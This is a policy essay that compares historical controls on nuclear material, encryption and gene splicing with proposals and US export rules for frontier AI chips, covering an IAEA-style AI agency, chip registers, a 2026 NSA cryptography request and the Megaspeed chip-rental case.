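The industry now provides the cover itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether anyone pays for damage above that limit. No accident has severely tested the system. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to payments of about $71 million, but the damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. The law would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion. Critics therefore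 call the law a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims would get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits.

By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running in the United States, two of them built without subsidies. Private nuclear power there had needed a licensing system, borrowed fuel and a limit on liability. If governments start to license frontier AI models, developers may well ask for a similar limit on their liability.

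### Why the Baruch Plan failed

While Congress was debating the McMahon bill, the United States proposed handing the most dangerous parts of nuclear energy to an international body. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan drawn up by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would have a worldwide monopoly on most major areas of atomic energy. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the planners relied more on having the authority own and run the dangerous plants than on inspecting national ones. Congress allowed for such a treaty in the 1946 Act by providing that any later international agreement would override the Act where the two conflicted.

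Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch had added a demand that violators be punished without exception, and that no country be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards, whereas the Americans wanted controls first and would then give up their bombs in stages. The Soviets also insisted on keeping the veto. The American plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American proposals by ten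 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. However, in August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and the files do not show that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

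Not all Americans were eager to give up their monopoly on the bomb, either. Groves believed that the Soviets would need another decade or two to build one, and Secretary of State James Byrnes saw the monopoly as a trump card in negotiations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that the lead would last only three or four years, and they were nearly right. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

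### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

The next attempt, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was less ambitious. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it owns no national reactors or enrichment plants. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that such partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a world monopoly.

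Even partial enforcement took a long time to build. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, greatly expanded the agency's work. Five countries could keep the nuclear weapons they already had, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Members also agreed not to export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards applied. The model agreement for inspections followed in the early 1970s, about 13 years after the agency began.

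The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. An operator records how much nuclear material a plant has, how much arrives and how much leaves. Inspectors check these records against their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there.

Some gap is normal, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors need to know whether the gap is large enough to matter, so the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. The main figures are:

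- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up 20% or more
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level, including ordinary reactor fuel

These figures allow for losses in processing, so a significant quantity is not the same as a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* makes the same distinction. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% contains 75 kg of uranium-235 in nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium, which is hard to lose by accident. Plutonium in liquid or powder form is harder to account for. If a plant processes 800 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, or one significant quantity, and the seals and cameras matter most at plants like that.

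Inspectors also have the least access in countries that have nuclear weapons. In 2024 the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily accepted safeguards at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accepted them only for particular facilities and materials.

### Uranium and chips compared

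Belfield calls the analogy between enriching uranium and training an AI model "highly suggestive". Both need something rare, expensive and difficult to make. The comparison works better on some points than on others:

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Gives off radiation, though shielding can hide it; reactors and most enrichment plants are large | One chip is easy to hide; a training cluster needs a large building and a great deal of power |
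| Number of producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the exporters' list | One to three companies at many steps |
| Civilian use | Most reactors use fuel far below weapons grade | The same chips serve science, business and armies |
| Can the product be copied? | No, every bomb needs its own material | Yes, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Who invented it? | Mainly a government project | Mainly private companies |

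Chips are easier to regulate than nuclear material, partly because they have fewer producers and partly because they fall behind within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. Belfield argues that this makes advanced chips hard to stockpile, since a developer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. A supplier country can therefore renew its leverage with each new generation of chips.

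Civilian uses of uranium are easier to control than civilian uses of chips. Inspectors can tell most power-station fuel from bomb material by its percentage of uranium-235, but chips have no equivalent measure. Belfield points out that the most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a control regime could exempt the chips in phones and cars. But this doesn't help officials tell a cluster used to design drugs from one used to design cyberweapons.

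There is also no fixed amount of computing power that makes a model dangerous. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to use figures that hardly change. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a regulator would have to revise any equivalent figure for chips repeatedly.

An even more important difference is that AI models can be copied. A government that controls fissile material also controls the number of bombs, because each bomb uses up some of the supply. Chips can be reused after a training run, and the model they produced can spread without them. Controlling chips can therefore delay the development of a dangerous model, but it can't remove copies that have already spread.

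The last row of the table matters most for the forecasts of a national AI project. The 1946 Act took very little from private companies because there was hardly any private nuclear industry. One section required the president to transfer the government's existing fissile material, weapons, plants and patents to the new commission. A similar law for AI would take chips, datacentres and models from some of the world's largest companies, and under the 1946 terms the government would have to compensate them. The Act shows that the United States will keep a dangerous technology it already owns, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would seize one from private companies.

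### An IAEA or an NPT for AI

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, the Pope and several AI companies called for an AI version of the IAEA. Belfield found that these calls lacked detail and tried to supply it through two proposals that depend on each other.

The first proposal is an International AI Agency, which would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether developers followed them and help more countries share the benefits. It would grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes and might eventually inspect datacentres. The other proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, copies the export rule in the NPT. Only countries that met the agency's standards could buy large numbers of advanced chips.

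The agreement would start with a register of who owns the chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. Each chip could then have a unique ID number, and auditors could make random checks. Later chips might help to prove their location. An inspector would send a chip a coded message and time the response, which would take slightly too long if someone had secretly moved the chip to another continent. Chips might also need a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which they would slow down or stop.

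Such a register would need to detect the loss of enough chips for a training run that warrants extra scrutiny, for which Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. About 29,000 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in 100 days, assuming each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak. That would be a rough "significant quantity" of chips. Stanford HAI's figure for the world's AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, so a register that omitted 1% of it would be missing enough for almost six such runs. Accounting for chips looks more manageable at a single datacentre, where an inspector can count the racks.

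But counting chips reveals less than counting uranium. To make a bomb from reactor fuel, a country has to move the fuel or change it, and inspectors can look for either. A developer, however, can start a forbidden training run without moving any chips from their registered locations. To address this, Belfield proposes regular usage reports and coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. This could work without showing inspectors the developer's data or code, but the IAEA's record offers little guidance because uranium has no equivalent problem.

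Belfield also answers three common objections: that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger, that training depends on physical machines, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The IAEA was slow to develop, however, and Belfield accepts that an AI version might take years or decades.

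Membership is a harder problem, because Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The chip agreement would then put most pressure on countries that import chips and have no strict AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would put little pressure on the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, and would give China another reason to make its own chips. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this unfair, as they do the NPT. The NPT has still worked reasonably well, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If the most dangerous AI models come from the countries already in the lead, an agreement that mainly restrains the others will miss most of the risk.

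The proposed agency would also share the AEC's old problem of having to both promote and regulate a technology. Belfield sees this dual role as a strength because the promise of shared benefits gives countries a reason to join. He may be right, but the Lake Erie reactor shows the danger that can arise when officials are eager for a technology to succeed. If governments create such an agency, they could at least publish its safety findings and have separate staff decide whether a developer has met the standards.

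The chip register is the most practical part of the plan. It needs only the cooperation of a few companies and the governments that already regulate them, not a world authority or a promise from China. An agency with real power over both American and Chinese developers would face the same difficulty Baruch did, because each government would have to accept limits before it could be sure the other had.

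## Encryption and gene splicing, which the state did not take over

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost as much a government activity as building atomic bombs, and most serious American work on it was done inside the NSA, which protects the government's communications and intercepts other countries'. Gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms, came out of university laboratories. Many officials thought both technologies were too dangerous to leave alone. Yet by 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world, and Congress has never passed a general law on gene-splicing research.

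### Asking academics to show their papers first

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a practical system the next year. These discoveries made encryption useful to ordinary businesses, which, unlike armies, cannot send a key by courier to every stranger they sell to by computer.

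The NSA had no clear power to stop academics from publishing. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineers' association that speakers at a coming conference might break the arms export rules. The talks went ahead. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The order made it a crime for him to discuss his invention, but the government withdrew it within months, after protests.

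Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, had argued for a legal power of review, but he settled for a voluntary system. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author to hold a paper back, and the author could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. The system did not cover researchers abroad or companies that wanted to sell encryption.

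### Encryption as a munition

The government had more leverage over companies because it controlled exports. The State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, in the same legal category as tanks and missiles, so nobody could export it without a licence. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But software companies disliked making two versions of a product, so many sold the weak export version to everybody.

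In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software for export quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The browser company Netscape used 128-bit keys in its American version, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won a public contest by recovering a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A student could do this, so the limit left foreign customers exposed to many people besides the NSA.

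The Clinton administration had tried a compromise in April 1993. The Clipper chip, which the NSA designed for telephones, offered strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key to every chip. Police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen in. Buying the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone wanted it. Foreign customers in particular had no reason to choose a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access, and within about two years the plan had failed.

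In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Anyone could put open source code online after notifying the department.

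### Why the limits failed

Software costs almost nothing to copy, and borders do little to stop it from spreading. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules exempted printed books. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code (the text programmers write) of a new version and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program.

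In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Under Ding and Dafoe's test for strategic technologies, encryption was still important, but the United States no longer had much of an advantage to protect. Online shops and banks also needed encryption, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

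The courts added to the pressure. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department classed the program as a munition, and he sued. When the Commerce Department took over the controls and wrote its own regulations, he added that department as a defendant. In 1997 a federal district court ruled that the new rules were also an unconstitutional restraint on speech and barred the Commerce Department from enforcing them, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports.

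On 6 May 1999 an appeals court upheld that judgment by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, treated the regulations as a licensing scheme for publications. American courts are more suspicious of rules that stop people from speaking than of rules that punish them afterwards. Fletcher found that the regulations burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explains that the majority argued source code is a form of expression and so gets the same protection as any other speech.

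The appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that panel could decide. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but most of the controls had gone by then. The lawsuits probably hurried a change that foreign competition and industry lobbying would have brought anyway.

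For most of the 1990s, the controls kept encryption weak in a large part of the world's commercial software, which presumably suited the NSA. In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which put their visitors at risk.

### Gene splicing and the power of the grant

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. The scientists had no evidence that such work had hurt anyone, but the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut. No law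 backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous would have to wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

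The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment and banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of organisms with spliced genes. The penalty for breaking the guidelines was the loss of NIH money.

Losing NIH grants was a serious threat to a university scientist. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples with altered genes, without his university's approval. American regulators had no authority over the hospitals, but the NIH could still punish Cline, and he lost some of his grants. Later versions of the NIH's guidelines covered all gene splicing at any institution that took NIH money for such research, even projects that somebody else paid for.

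A company that took no federal money was free to ignore the gene-splicing guidelines. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, opened in April 1976, two months before they came out. Most companies said they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and they had reason to, since an accident would have alarmed their neighbours and probably led to a law. Some local governments did not want to rely on voluntary compliance. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including Harvard, MIT and private firms.

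In 1977 the Carter administration, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers all backed federal legislation that would have covered private laboratories, and Kennedy wanted a new commission to run the system. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over two years, and none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills because they had decided that a permanent regulator would be worse than the risk. They also had new evidence from specialists in infectious disease, who concluded in 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Other work suggested that bacteria exchange genes with distantly related species in nature. The NIH began to loosen its own rules at the start of 1979.

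The voluntary system looks good in hindsight partly because the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Nobody knows how well it would have worked if a company had found an experiment that was both profitable and truly hazardous.

Gene splicing is also a weaker counterexample than encryption, because its strategic value in the 1970s was mostly a guess. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the American armed forces had no programme that needed the technology. Soviet leaders did want biological weapons, and their state took over part of gene splicing to develop them. After signing the treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union built a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to make them.

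### The cryptography request of December 2026

In December 2026 the NSA was again asking researchers to hold back work on cryptography, this time at AI companies. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

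*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on private talks, held since the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were advancing faster than expected in the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption people rely on, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

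On 2 December the NSA told agencies that run national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics and should also withstand future quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread danger.

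Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both planned to move their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

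The statement neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. It defended testing unreleased models on the ground that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It also cited an argument made the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should take care when disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less testing means less reason for trust. And nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but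 the history of the 1990s supports her second point.

Goldwasser's argument is weaker against a short pause. If officials mainly fear theft, a pause limits what can be stolen, and even six months would give the companies time for much of their own move to safer systems. Whether that is worth the lost warning time depends on how close Chinese researchers are to the same results, which neither she nor the companies can know.

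The request most resembles the voluntary review of 1981, since it apparently relied on cooperation rather than a legal order. But VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart, but officials who can quietly hold back a model have the kind of discretion Fletcher objected to in 1999. Without a published rule, outsiders have little to challenge in court.

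### Where AI resembles these cases

A published AI model is as easy to copy as PGP, and Chinese developers already offer capable models for download, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave foreign users with alternatives. The courts have not settled whether weights are protected as speech. Even if a model stays on its developer's servers, others can copy some of its ability by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it requires no access to the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*.

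Bernstein could write Snuffle on an ordinary computer, and a university could equip a gene-splicing laboratory from its normal budget. To make a frontier model, a developer has to pay for a huge training cluster before there is anything to copy. Extending the cryptography findings may be similarly expensive, if it really takes as much computing power as the companies described. In that case the NSA has only a few companies to deal with, whereas in 1981 it had to win over a whole academic field.

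The NIH's method would work poorly for AI. It worked for gene splicing because university biologists depended on federal grants, but frontier developers get their money from private investment and sales. A condition on research grants would reach academics, who rarely train the largest models, and miss nearly all the companies that do. Those companies all depend on chips, though, and the US government has restricted chip exports since 2022.

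## Export controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. It wanted to slow China's progress in weapons and surveillance that depend on AI. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under a 2018 law that lets it issue rules without consulting the public first. BIS later defended its haste on the grounds that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

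### How the rules measure a chip

The current measure dates from October 2023, when BIS replaced a less precise version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the basic calculation in AI. The industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the "trillions of operations a second" on a manufacturer's data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips tend to work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

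The A100, Nvidia's best AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The same sum for other chips, using their manufacturers' specifications, gives:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
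| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the limits in the rules. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it met a threshold for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's link to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, which became the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

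In 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could avoid the TPP limit by splitting a powerful design into several small chips and selling them together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit. But its density would still be about 19, so it would need a licence under the 2023 rule, which covers any datacentre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For a middle tier of weaker chips, exporters only had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

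Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The middle tier started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, so the H20 narrowly missed both and needed neither a licence nor a notice. BIS had written its limits with training in mind, and the H20 is poor for training because it has only 15% of the H100's processing power. But it is good at running finished models. Its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a model.

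### Foreign factories and chipmaking machines

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. BIS applies it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made chips if their maker uses certain American technology or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Since 2023 the rule has applied anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese, so sending a chip from Taiwan to a Chinese-owned datacentre in Malaysia requires an American licence.

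A factory may not know what a customer's design is for. BIS therefore told factories to treat it as a warning sign when a Chinese company orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A factory that receives such an order has to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the restricted chips. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for making advanced processors and memory, and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. American toolmakers would have lost sales to foreign rivals if the Netherlands and Japan had not adopted similar controls in 2023. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment and restricted high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements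 to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

Chinese factories still have many of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines. In 2023, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used them to make a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone by printing the finest layers in several passes. This method is slower and wastes more chips than using an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

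In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would get nothing. Most other countries would each have a quota of 790 million TPP until 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could bring in more. The rule also covered the weights of the largest unpublished models.

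Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would burden companies and offend dozens of friendly countries. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor about China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. An "is-informed" letter like this one binds its recipient immediately, without a published rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. The administration reversed its position in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences.

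In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. BIS had previously refused applications to export such chips to China by default. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,912, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit products already on sale.

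The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales of a chip will not exceed half its American sales, and that the Chinese sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any who will use the chips remotely from China or several other countries. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications for Chinese companies' datacentres outside China, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a datacentre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore.

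By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all the chips were at least as powerful as an H200, they would equal about 5% of Stanford HAI's figure for the world's AI compute. None had shipped by May, partly because the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

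### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

A Chinese developer that could not buy restricted chips could rent them in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose far higher among chip importers than the size of their economies would suggest. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the datacentre capacity in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

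Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming firm's offshore unit in 2023, became a large Nvidia customer in the region. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* reports the claim that Megaspeed made about $2 billion of chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Sending the chips to China without a licence would be smuggling, but renting them to Chinese companies may have been legal at the time.

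The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and the Singaporean authorities inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department now leads the criminal case, but the authorities have not disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*.

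The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). China calls the allegation groundless, and the US attorney general has said that investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. On the same day, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology.

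At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. Members of the House were already sceptical, saying that Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted him in private testimony the day before (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

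The Commerce Department also faces questions about its handling of the Megaspeed case. According to a *New York Times* account that Lau and colleagues summarise, its agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it moved to the Justice Department afterwards. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

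The government restricted remote access to rented chips in the middle of the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

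Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a datacentre in any country if it knows the datacentre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A datacentre that already has the chips needs permission to start renting them out on that scale. Suppliers have to ask who the datacentre's customers are and who owns them. If the datacentre will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Shopping and social media companies can still rent chips for recommending products and content. Separately, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates now need a licence in most cases.

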